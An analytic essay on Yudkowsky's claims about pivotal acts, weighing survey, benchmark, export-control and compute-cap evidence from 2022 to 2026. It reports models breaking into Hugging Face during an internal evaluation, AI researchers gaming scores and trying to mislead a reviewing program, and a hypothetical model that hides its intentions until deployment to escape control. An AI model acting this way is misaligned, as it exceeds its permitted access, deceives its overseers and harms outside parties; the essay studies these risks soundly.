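| Many measures lower the hazard, and none would be enough alone | Refuted | Not affected |
| A passively safe AI does something sufficient that people could not do | Refuted | Refuted |
| A dangerous but aligned AI stops all other developers | Not refuted | Not refuted |

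The requirement claim can therefore never be more probable than the no-weak-act claim. Suppose someone is 80 percent sure that no weak pivotal act exists, and thinks that if none exists, there is a 50 percent chance that people can't end the danger by other means. They should give the requirement claim a probability of at most 40 percent. The two probabilities can be far apart. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch thinks Yudkowsky is right about weak acts but still rejects the conclusion that one developer's AI must save the world.

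How much item 7 excludes also depends on who "we" are in "we can't just go do that right now". If "we" means everybody, including the governments of the United States and China, then "we" can already bring about a worldwide halt, and an AI that merely helped would not be performing a weak pivotal act. If "we" means a few hundred people worried about AI, they are far from able to bring about a halt themselves. An AI that helped them do so would be a counterexample to item 7, provided it was passively safe and didn't use superhuman manipulation.

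Yudkowsky's explanation suggests the narrower group, since he says that "you" face opponents of roughly equal ability who don't want anyone to stop them. On that reading, the wording alone doesn't rule out AI-assisted diplomacy, so he has to argue that it would fail, as he did when he told Ngo that effective monitoring was not politically feasible.

A treaty would also have to last to refute the requirement claim, because a supporter could say that any halt had only delayed the catastrophe. Yudkowsky doesn't say how many years would be enough. If he requires a guarantee for all time, no treaty could count against the claim, and he would be protecting it in the same way that the exclusion protects item 7. A fairer test would be whether the treaty lasts long enough for researchers to solve alignment, which he thinks they might do in a hundred years with unlimited retries.

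### Eight alignment researchers

In 2022, eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave their opinions of the whole list, which the team published without names in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. The requirement claim was one of the four items they disagreed with most. The no-weak-act claim and items 4, 5 and 9 were among those that most divided the team.

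According to the summary, the team thought it necessary to end the acute risk period but rejected the assumption that a few actors would end it through one "discrete unilateral action". So most of the disagreement with item 6 was about how the period should end and who should end it.

The members also wrote comments, most of which begin with a rating. Not everyone commented on every item, so the rows in the next table don't add up to eight.

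| Item, as the team summarized it | Agree or mostly agree | Unclear | Disagree or mostly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4: The world can't just decide not to build AGI | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 5: Narrow AI is insufficient | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 6: A pivotal act is necessary | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 7: There are no weak pivotal acts | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 9: A pivotal act is a dangerous regime | 2 | 0 | 2 |

All three members who agreed with item 7 qualified their agreement. One agreed if a pivotal act means a "discrete, powerful, gameboard-flipping action", and another if the act must prevent any other AGI from coming into existence. The third agreed with caveats about cooperation. Someone could give any of these answers and still think that people could survive without such an act. The answers therefore show less support for Yudkowsky's strategy than the count of three to one suggests.

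The member who disagreed with item 7 gave two reasons. The first was that there may be engineering solutions that don't involve a highly capable general agent, which would refute the claim if they worked. The second was that people may not need to deploy even a narrow AI. That counts against item 6 but not item 7, because Yudkowsky excludes whatever people can do already. But the team's one-sentence summary of item 7 left out this exclusion, and some members were looking at the summaries when they answered, so the summary may partly explain the disagreement.

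One team member's comment on item 6 closely fits the distinction between judgment and prediction. The member was unsure about the item because ending the acute risk period is necessary, but people could do it rather than an AGI. A colleague who strongly disagreed with the item thought Yudkowsky had the politics backwards. Yudkowsky imagines a tiny group responsible for saving the world, while the colleague expected a tiny group to want to build a tremendously ambitious AGI and the vast majority of the world to oppose it. The task would then be to help the majority get its way. This is a forecast about public opinion, and people can test it without building anything.

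The team also largely agreed with item 8, Yudkowsky's claim that an AI's abilities spread from problems people want it to solve to problems they don't want it to solve. They would probably have rejected that item if they had thought it easy to build an AI that was very capable at one task but incapable of others. So their doubts about item 7 seem to come less from optimism about narrow AI than from uncertainty about how much power is needed and what people could do by cooperating. The team listed both questions among its main points of disagreement.

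The organizers noticed that members often agreed with a statement but not with its implications for the risk, and then chose a rating somewhere in the middle. They wished they had collected separate scores for the statement and its implications. That would have helped most with items that are partly definitions, such as item 7 or item 3 (on the "first critical try"). One member remarked that item 3 is a truism if "dangerous" means that failure leads to extinction.

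The survey's eight respondents all worked for one company, which is one of the developers that a pivotal act would have to stop, so their answers can't establish whether any item is true. The survey is more useful as evidence of how specialists understood the claims. Many of them began by saying what they took the terms to mean.

The survey's organizer, who posts as Vika, wrote in a later comment that they had not repeated the survey but expected the team's views to be much the same or somewhat further towards disagreement. Citing progress in AI governance and broad acknowledgement of the risks, Vika felt "somewhat more optimistic about global cooperation than a year ago". That is a reason to be less confident in items 4 and 6, but it doesn't affect item 7, except for acts in which a weak AI helps people to cooperate.

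### What a failed search can show

If item 7 is a prediction, it needs evidence, and part of Yudkowsky's evidence is that people have looked for weak pivotal acts without finding one. How far this supports him depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Let *p* be the probability that a weak pivotal act exists, as judged before the search, and let *q* be the chance that the search would have found it if it did. After the search fails, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that one exists as

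*p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*)

Someone who starts with a 0.3 probability that a weak pivotal act exists, and thinks the search had an even chance of finding one if it did, should lower that probability to about 0.18 after the search fails. If the search had only a 0.1 chance of finding one, the probability falls only to about 0.28.

| Probability before the search | After, if *q* = 0.1 | After, if *q* = 0.5 | After, if *q* = 0.9 |
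|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.19 |

For a failed search to lower the probability that a weak pivotal act exists from 0.3 to below 0.05, the search would need to have had about an 88 percent chance of finding such an act if there was one. That figure is hard to defend for a small community working on a problem that combines computer science, biology, espionage and diplomacy. Most of the searchers worked on AI, and would have been better at finding a technical solution than a diplomatic one.

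Having more searchers makes their failure stronger evidence only if they think differently. If a weak pivotal act exists and ten people each have an independent 10 percent chance of finding it, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Their failure would lower the probability that such an act exists from 0.3 to about 0.13. If all ten share the same training and overlook the same things, they are little better than one searcher, and the probability falls only to about 0.28. Secrecy further weakens the evidence for outsiders. If *q* is 0.5 but a successful searcher would keep quiet half the time, outsiders had only a 0.25 chance of hearing about the act, and should lower their probability only to about 0.24.

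A search can also go out of date. How much capability an act needs depends partly on what governments are willing to do, so an idea that people rightly dismissed one year may be good enough a few years later. New kinds of narrow AI also give searchers more options to consider. Someone relying on the search should therefore use a lower *q* for acts that depend on recent conditions.

Besides relying on the search, Yudkowsky says of a weak act that there is "no reason why it should exist", which amounts to arguing for a low *p* from the start. His reason is that stopping everyone takes a great deal of power. The table shows that his conclusion has to depend mainly on this argument. Someone who finds it convincing and starts at 0.1 will end between 0.01 and 0.09 whatever they think of the searchers. Someone who starts at 0.7 will still think a weak act more likely than not unless the search had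 at least a 57 percent chance of finding one.

How to use such a number depends on the decision. A developer who has to choose a plan this year can only use an act that somebody has already named, and since none is known, the developer can't plan around one even if it exists. A funder deciding whether to pay for another search needs the probability that there is an act to find. If that probability is 0.18, a new search with an even chance of finding an existing act would succeed about 9 percent of the time, which might be well worth paying for if the alternative is to align a dangerous AI on the first try.

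## What language models have shown so far

Nobody has built an AI that could stop every other developer, so nobody has tested items 6 and 7 directly. But by the end of 2026, researchers had measured several things the argument depends on, such as how fast rivals catch up with a leader and how much alignment research an AI can do. This evidence all comes from language models, and nobody has shown that any of them could perform a pivotal act. The evidence can show whether Yudkowsky's premises hold at lower levels of capability, and sometimes how the measurements are changing over time.

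### How quickly rivals catch up

Item 4 forecasts that five other dangerous actors will emerge within two years of the first. The closest available test of this is how long followers take to match a leader's performance. Researchers usually compare closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They take an open model, find a closed one that did equally well, and count the time between the two releases.

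The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applied this method to hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found that GLM-5.2, an open model released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as a closed model four months older. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 only matched a closed model almost seven months older. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, got a similar result for GLM-5.3 by combining many cyber tests. Epoch AI publishes an index of general capability that combines many benchmarks into one score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days that open models took to reach earlier leading scores.

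| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, from January 2026 | General capability | About 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Days to reach earlier leading scores | 93 days |

These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a gap of four months would be nearly eight. Even so, every estimate is well below two years, and most are close to the six months that Yudkowsky gives the next developer in item 5.

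The number of followers is also close to his. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it scored 150 on Epoch AI's index. By 20 April 2026, less than nine months later, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Moonshot and Alibaba each had a model that scored at least as high. These five took well under half the time given in item 4. The count is rough, because each score has a margin of error of several points and Alibaba's model beat GPT-5 by less than one point.

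The same data support his claim that weaker groups can repeat what only the strongest could do before. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a quarter of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-4 three years earlier, and Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher.

Leading models also lose first place quickly. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and Epoch AI finds that no later model has led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. A company sometimes overtakes its own model, so companies lead for longer than these figures suggest. But a developer that spent six months checking a new system before using it could no longer count on still being ahead.

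The rapid spread of recent models suggests a problem for Yudkowsky's strategy. In item 6 he wants someone to act while only one or a few developers have AGI, and he told Ngo that this period would last between three months and two years in the best case. If AGI spreads as fast as recent models have, the period will be near the short end of that range. The leader would then have less time to align the AI it would use to stop other developers, even though stopping them would be more urgent.

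These lags show how fast developers match the leader's test results when the leader sells its model to the public, not whether a follower could destroy the world. Some of that speed may depend on public access, which lets followers use distillation, or training their own models on the outputs of a better one. A leader with a dangerous AI might keep it secret, leaving followers nothing to distil, although a thief who stole the model's parameters would close the gap at once. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that tighter controls on chip exports and better defences against distillation could widen the gap between Chinese and Western models to about nine months. How fast rivals catch up therefore depends partly on policy, which Yudkowsky's figure of two years doesn't take into account.

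### Harm from systems that are far from pivotal

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organizations, so they could use it to secure important software. Some people suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks and finds that the model was roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of the benchmarks test whether an AI can exploit a known weakness in software.

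The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at *finding* weaknesses is less clear. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 large organizations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May, but those organizations were also searching much harder because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use. In curl, a program that other AI tools had reportedly already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. In AISI's tests, it completed one long simulated attack in three out of ten attempts, and no other model had ever completed it. AISI notes that its simulated networks lack active defenders.

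By withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic also tried, on a small scale, the kind of restraint that, according to item 4, only delays the problem. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued that nobody could keep such abilities from malicious users any longer, because open models had nearly caught up. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was more cautious. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, and warns that past lags don't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made. Both sides can accept that restraint gained some months, which are more useful if people spend them repairing software.

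On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its most advanced models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* calls this the first reported case in which leading models breached another company's defences during a developer's own testing.

Whether such models were passively safe depends on how much harm counts. Yudkowsky's definition refers to great harm. If the threshold is a billion deaths, there is no evidence that any 2026 model could have caused that many, so the models in the incident still count as weak. But if passively safe means that a developer can run the system without special precautions and expect no victims, these models were plainly not passively safe. Many people who hope for a weak pivotal act probably have something like the second meaning in mind,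 since they want an AI that its owners can use without first solving alignment.

The incident therefore supports one of Yudkowsky's arguments, made in item 36, that boxes work only on relatively weak systems. Several proposed weak acts, such as the theorem prover and the alignment textbook, depend on keeping a capable AI in a box. Here the effects of an internal test reached another company, even though the systems involved were nowhere near able to shut down the world's GPUs. A developer that planned to box something stronger would need much better containment.

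It also helps his critics. The failure was limited, people noticed it, and OpenAI disclosed it. Yudkowsky's first critical try is the first one at which an error is fatal, so he never denied that smaller failures could come earlier. But the more of them there are, the more chances developers have to learn before that try, and the more evidence Critch's influential outsiders have that the danger is real. (Their response belongs with the discussion of international agreements.)

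The incident also offers a little evidence about defence. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted there finds this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. ORF Middle East adds that only a few hundred approved organizations can use the American models best at hacking, and that nobody drawing up such a list can foresee who will be attacked next. This resembles one of Byrnes's reasons for doubting that good AIs will protect the world, which was that their owners may not let them act. A weaker model that anyone could download helped somewhat here, which supports Christiano's idea that ordinary AIs can take away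 easy opportunities from hostile ones. But this is only one case, and the attackers were not trying to kill anyone.

### Alignment research by present systems

Christiano predicted that AIs would help with alignment research well before they became catastrophically dangerous. Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran the most direct test so far in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that already had public tests, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and seeking power. For each one, they gave five copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 up to 48 hours to find a training method to reduce the behaviour in a small open model. The AIs read earlier research, proposed methods, shared results and tried again. Each attempt could use one chip for about half an hour.

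The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 would score one half, because it closed half of the gap to a perfect result. The AIs tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five tests. With two tests, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of the two shares, so a method that closed 90 percent of the gap on one test and 10 percent on the other would score 0.3. A method that failed to improve one of them would score zero. This made it hard to succeed by exploiting the quirks of a single test.

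The leading method for each of the ten behaviours also improved results on a test the AIs had never seen. The gains held when the researchers applied the selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety had up to eight hours to propose methods. They submitted 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten behaviours. For all seven, the AIs found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. An AI cost about 4 dollars an hour to run, while each person received 150. The AIs did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction.

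The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, and Chen and colleagues say it is not a direct one. The people could not see how their ideas performed and improve them, which is how the AIs spent most of their time. The AIs also submitted about 150 scored methods per behaviour, against roughly four human ideas. Even if all the methods had been equally good and their scores had differed only through random error, the best of 150 would look about 1.6 standard deviations better than the best of four. The AIs also had very little to beat on three of the seven behaviours, where no human idea scored above zero once the researchers had excluded those that damaged the model's general abilities.

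That check for damage was also lenient. On a test of following instructions, scores fell for all ten selected methods, and five of them lost between 9.5 and 12 points. The check would reliably have detected only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

A smaller experiment in the study is more relevant to Yudkowsky's argument. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 to reduce all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that version's score on an automated behavioural audit to 65 percent. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. If each generation of AI could do this for the next, people might reach an aligned powerful system in small steps. But the two models were very close in ability, and the audit could measure only failures that someone had thought to look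 for.

The researchers caught AIs cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Usually an AI had retested the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight cases it had tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods reported in the study came from these attempts. However, the program that looked for cheating was also based on Claude Opus 4.8, so it may share some of the AIs' blind spots.

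*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes a more general argument of this kind about research that nobody can score automatically. It predicts that such work will contain undetected systematic errors, because training removes only the mistakes that reviewers catch. AIs built from the same parameters and data will also tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right. Several alignment textbooks from one model could share an error for the same reason.

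Experience with ordinary projects supports the same conclusion. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at Arcadia Impact in which each run produced a couple of hundred jargon-filled sets of changes. Researchers who read the records often got the wrong impression. Anthropic was more hopeful after an earlier experiment. It concluded that AIs can already do research whose results a program can grade, so the main task left for people is to design good measures.

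Christiano has been right so far about problems that can be graded, since AIs did useful alignment work before any became catastrophically dangerous. Yudkowsky's doubts were about work that people can't easily judge, and those problems remain largely untested. None of this is a weak pivotal act, because developers can ignore better training methods. But at 4 dollars an hour, cost is hardly a reason to ignore them, so these methods could reduce the danger from many developers' AIs if they also work on the failures that matter most.

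### Persuasion after the Twitter example

Yudkowsky's example of an inadequate act was GPT-4 improving debate on Twitter. By 2026, AI was considerably better at arguing than that example suggests. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AIs with several groups of people in nearly 19,000 text conversations. These groups included 56 elite debaters, who chose the political issues, had three weeks' notice and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the AIs shifted their ratings 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In another experiment, an AI raised more than three times as much extra money for the charity Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

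The advantage came mainly from speed. The AIs wrote replies of almost 300 words in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and accurate and inaccurate claims seemed to work about equally well.

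Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

These results don't refute the Twitter example, because Yudkowsky's claim was that even an AI that argued well wouldn't stop the next laboratory. The participants had agreed to take part and talked for about 14 minutes, whereas a minister or a company director can decline to talk. Opponents of a ban could also use the same AI. A lasting shift of two points in public opinion might matter in a country that is already close to banning dangerous AI, but would do little elsewhere.

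The study bears on Yudkowsky's warning to Ngo that arguments compelling enough to change the world would amount to superhuman manipulation. The AIs beat experts mostly by supplying more claims, without needing an irresistible argument. That is reassuring about existing models, and it suggests that making a capable boxed AI write short messages slowly could be a useful precaution. Nobody has shown that this would protect an operator from a much stronger system, or from one that had months to work on the same person.

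The result is a problem for any proposal that needs an AI to be good at research and bad at manipulation, because the general-purpose models of 2026 were good at both. The study doesn't show how closely the two skills are linked, since developers train these models on human conversation as well as science, and it didn't test a model trained only on mathematics.

### Scoring the list after four years

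In a 2026 review of Yudkowsky's list, the LessWrong writer lc assesses many of its items against the models developers had built by then. lc still agrees with most of the list, but concludes that four years of progress have fit Christiano's predictions better than Yudkowsky's.

On item 4, lc thinks governments could halt AI development, partly because building and running AI models depends on hundreds of thousands of people. This is a reasonable argument, but no government has tried, so that part of the item remains untested. The other part is about how fast rivals catch up. Yudkowsky was right that they would, and they may have done so faster than he predicted.

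lc has a better case on item 11. Christiano had answered it by predicting that early powerful AIs would train on short tasks and then work on larger projects alongside people. lc points out that developers now train models this way, and that scientists and programmers use them as Christiano described. Christiano made this prediction when GPT-3 was the best-known language model, and it came true. A commenter replied that lc was thinking of fairly ordinary advances, while item 11 is about whether anyone should trust an AGI to design and carry out a pivotal act. Experience with programming assistants can't answer that question, so lc and the commenter are restating their disagreement here.

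On item 30, lc gives the example of computer security. The AIs of April 2026 were much better at it than lc, but lc thought they could do almost nothing that lc wouldn't understand if they explained each step. Much of their advantage came from patience and speed. This counts against Yudkowsky's broad statement that an AI whose actions people fully understand must be much weaker than they are in that field, but it is one person's impression, and people tend not to notice what they have failed to understand. The commenter answered that people might take months or years to understand a design for machines that burn GPUs, and that a deceptive AI could exploit every gap in their understanding. This claim concerns a different kind of AI, and nobody has tested it.

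| Item | What events have scored | What is still in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Rivals match a leader's performance within months | Whether governments could hold all of them back |
| 11 | Developers train AIs on short tasks, as Christiano expected | Whether those skills would carry over safely to a pivotal act |
| 30 | An AI can outperform a person and still do work the person can follow | Whether people could check a plan from an AI that meant to deceive them |

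People in the thread also disagreed about how closely an AI's skills are linked. lc argued that companies spend billions of dollars on training for particular fields because the skill being trained improves much faster than the others. One commenter answered that developers can push a single skill only slightly ahead, and that large gains come from improving the whole model. Another thought lc was closer to right, because the training that produced the first reasoning models had carried over to other tasks less than it might have. They agreed that only figures from inside the companies would settle this.

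One commenter disagreed with lc's overall score and thought that Christiano was ahead of Yudkowsky, but not by much. The commenter also reported that Christiano now gave only a 40 percent chance to a slow takeoff by his own definition.

Another commenter explained why a record without serious harm might be misleading. Suppose AI capability rises by one unit a month and is now 50 units below the level at which a system can escape human control. For the next 50 months, each new model looks harmless and safety methods seem to work, and then the danger appears after an ordinary upgrade. Someone watching in month 40 knows that the threshold is above the current model but can't tell whether it is 10 months away or 100. In the example, the first model to cross the threshold behaves well in every test until its developer deploys it. The Hugging Face incident is some evidence against this picture,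 because a limited kind of harm has already appeared in the open. But the incident doesn't show how an AI able to hide its intentions would behave, because the AI involved was careless enough to get caught.

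## Limiting computing power instead

Developers train their leading models on thousands of specialized chips. Governments can count these chips and restrict who gets them and how they are used, even if nobody can tell how far present models are from the danger. Governments don't need powerful AI to do this, so if such limits held for long enough, the requirement claim would be false. Yudkowsky objects in item 4 that "GPUs are everywhere".

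### Why chips are easier to control than algorithms

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard case for controlling chips. Anyone can copy data, algorithms or a finished model at almost no cost and still leave the owner with the original, whereas a chip is a physical object that can be in only one place at a time. Large groups of chips are easy to detect because they fill big buildings and use a lot of electricity. Very few companies can make the chips, and sellers can refuse to supply a buyer. Inspectors can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second.

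*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a supply chain that is still very narrow, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes a similar one.

| What an AI chip needs | Who supplies it |
|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML alone |
| Fabrication of the processor | TSMC, with about 90 percent of advanced production |
| Packaging that joins processor and memory | TSMC, almost entirely |
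| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |

These companies are based in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. According to Epoch AI, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 percent of the packaging and memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of the advanced processors. A government could therefore restrict AI chips at the packaging and memory stages without stopping factories from making processors for phones.

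Ownership of AI chips is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, so a regulator could require the chips' owners to check how their customers use them.

Item 4 is therefore right about the graphics cards in gaming computers but wrong about large clusters and the factories that supply them. Which of these kinds of hardware matters depends on how many chips it takes to build a fatal system, and on how long that number stays the same.

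### From the factory to the chip

The earliest point of control is the sale. Under export controls, a government bans companies from selling advanced chips, or the machines for making them, to certain buyers. These controls do little about chips that have already been delivered.

The next step is to register each chip's owner and location, and to have owners of large clusters report them. The US government had a version of this under an executive order of October 2023, which required companies to report large clusters, as well as training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

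A cap on training compute forbids runs above a certain number of operations. Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a unit, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. A large run might use 40 percent of that, so one H100 performs about 1.3 × 10²² operations a year. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take 40,000 H100s a year, and a run of 10²⁴ would take 80.

Governments also have to check that registered sites obey the cap. In the arrangement Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient, every AI chip sits in a monitored building. Inspectors use cameras and sensors on the power and network cables, and they rerun parts of the declared work to check the results. Because inspectors can cut the power to the whole building if they still have doubts, Koopmanschap and Barten think people can reliably control the chips they know about.

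Finally, manufacturers could build limits into the chips. Sastry and colleagues suggest letting chips communicate freely within a small approved group but only slowly with chips outside it. Suppose a training run has 100,000 steps, and the groups must exchange 200 gigabytes of updates after each one. Over a link that carries 50 gigabytes a second, the exchanges take less than five days in total. If the chips restrict the link to 0.125 gigabytes a second, the exchanges take about five years.

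Another proposal is for chips to check that they have a valid licence, which a regulator would renew periodically. A chip without one would slow down or stop. Alternatively, a large training run could require approval from several parties before it starts, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. Sastry and colleagues call these mechanisms "highly speculative" and warn that criminals, or an AI, might use a remote off-switch to disable computers that people depend on.

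### How well export controls have held

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about a third of China's compute and 3 percent of the world's. If all these chips were used for training, they could complete about 17 runs of 5 × 10²⁶ operations a year.

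The estimate depends on how much smuggling stays hidden. Known allegations cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and courts have not yet ruled on most of them. Epoch AI's central guess is that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of smuggled chips, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent. Its second estimate, based on the number of dealers in China and the size of their sales, gives an overlapping range.

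The alleged methods were simple. According to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have*, US prosecutors say that smugglers showed inspectors "dummy servers" and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers. Nvidia and its customers often leave inspections to local salespeople, who have a reason not to find anything. In another case, reporters found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. US authorities are investigating. The gap is evidence of weak enforcement, but it also suggests that counting chips is an effective check when it is done.

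A chip that could prove its identity and location electronically would make dummy servers much less useful. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) reports that Nvidia has said it will require some data centres outside the United States to use a tracking tool.

Much of China's access was legal. Chinese companies lease about 65 percent of the data-centre capacity in Johor, Malaysia, according to the same article. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* explains that companies in countries such as Singapore could buy advanced chips without a licence until November 2026, and could rent them out to Chinese customers. The US government also approved sales of nearly 900,000 chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, though these were mostly below the top of the range and may not all have been delivered.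 Nvidia's H200, the best-known of these chips, is about as fast as an H100, so officials may have approved more compute in six months than smugglers had moved in several years.

Controls on chipmaking machines have held better. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations finds that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC is stuck at an older generation of technology because it can't buy the equipment for newer ones. Even with generous assumptions about production, the analysis projects that Huawei's AI chips would provide about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025 and 2 percent in 2027. Yet only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include controls on this equipment, although four of them deal mainly with verification and don't set out a complete agreement.

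If smuggled chips are a third of China's compute and 3 percent of the world's, China has roughly a tenth of the total, but its best open models were only months behind the American leaders in 2026. Export controls have limited China's compute without giving the leaders a long lead. A worldwide cap would aim to stop the leaders too, and with fewer lawful buyers, smugglers would find it harder to disguise their purchases as legal ones.

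### How fast a cap wears out

The main difficulty is the progress in algorithms that item 4 describes. Suppose a fatal system would take 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train today, and governments ban all runs above 10²⁴. The need is 500 times the cap. If algorithms cut the need by a factor *g* every year, it falls to 5 × 10²⁶ / *g*^*t* after *t* years and reaches the cap when

*t* = ln(500) / ln(*g*)

The table also gives the result for a cap ten times higher and one ten times lower.

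| Yearly factor *g* | Cap of 10²⁵ | Cap of 10²⁴ | Cap of 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.6 years | 5.7 years | 7.8 years |
| 6 | 2.2 years | 3.5 years | 4.8 years |
| 16 | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.1 years |
| 60 | 1.0 years | 1.5 years | 2.1 years |

The lowest and highest rates come from *The Closing Window* (2026), which reports that published estimates range from 3 to 60. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) supports the low end. It takes the growth in the length of tasks that AIs can complete, subtracts the part due to extra compute, and attributes a factor of about 3.5 a year to algorithms. However, its estimate of compute's contribution uses only two model families.

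The rate of 6 is based on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on a common capability scale and looks for later models that reach the same level with less compute. The rate of 16 only illustrates fast progress within the published range.

Nobody knows whether 5 × 10²⁶ is the right figure either. If the fatal system needs only a tenth as much, the cap fails as early as one ten times higher would have. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a cap. The strictest forbids runs above 10²⁴ operations, another forbids them above 10²⁵, and the other two forbid them above 10²⁷. The fatal system in the example would be below the 10²⁷ limit from the first day, although both proposals with that limit would require a licence for runs of 10²⁵ operations or more.

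Sastry and colleagues have a partial answer to this problem. Better algorithms lower the cost of any given capability, but they also let the richest developers build more capable models, so the most capable models will probably still need enormous clusters that governments can regulate. This helps if the danger comes from whoever is furthest ahead, or if defenders with better models can contain developers who catch up later. It doesn't help if one fixed level of capability is enough to kill everyone, as Yudkowsky assumes, because the cost of reaching that level keeps falling.

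Governments could also lower the cap every year as algorithms improve. Lawful developers would then stay below the dangerous level, but inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller illegal sites.

### Hidden and scattered chips

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of enforcement most likely to fail. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look odd beside such a small building. In one test, an automated classifier of satellite images recognized every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a twelve-metre container.

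The next table shows when a hidden site could train the fatal system in one year of continuous work. The calculation uses the same initial requirement of 5 × 10²⁶ operations and the same output per chip.

| H100s at the hidden site | *g* = 3 | *g* = 6 | *g* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.3 years from now | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
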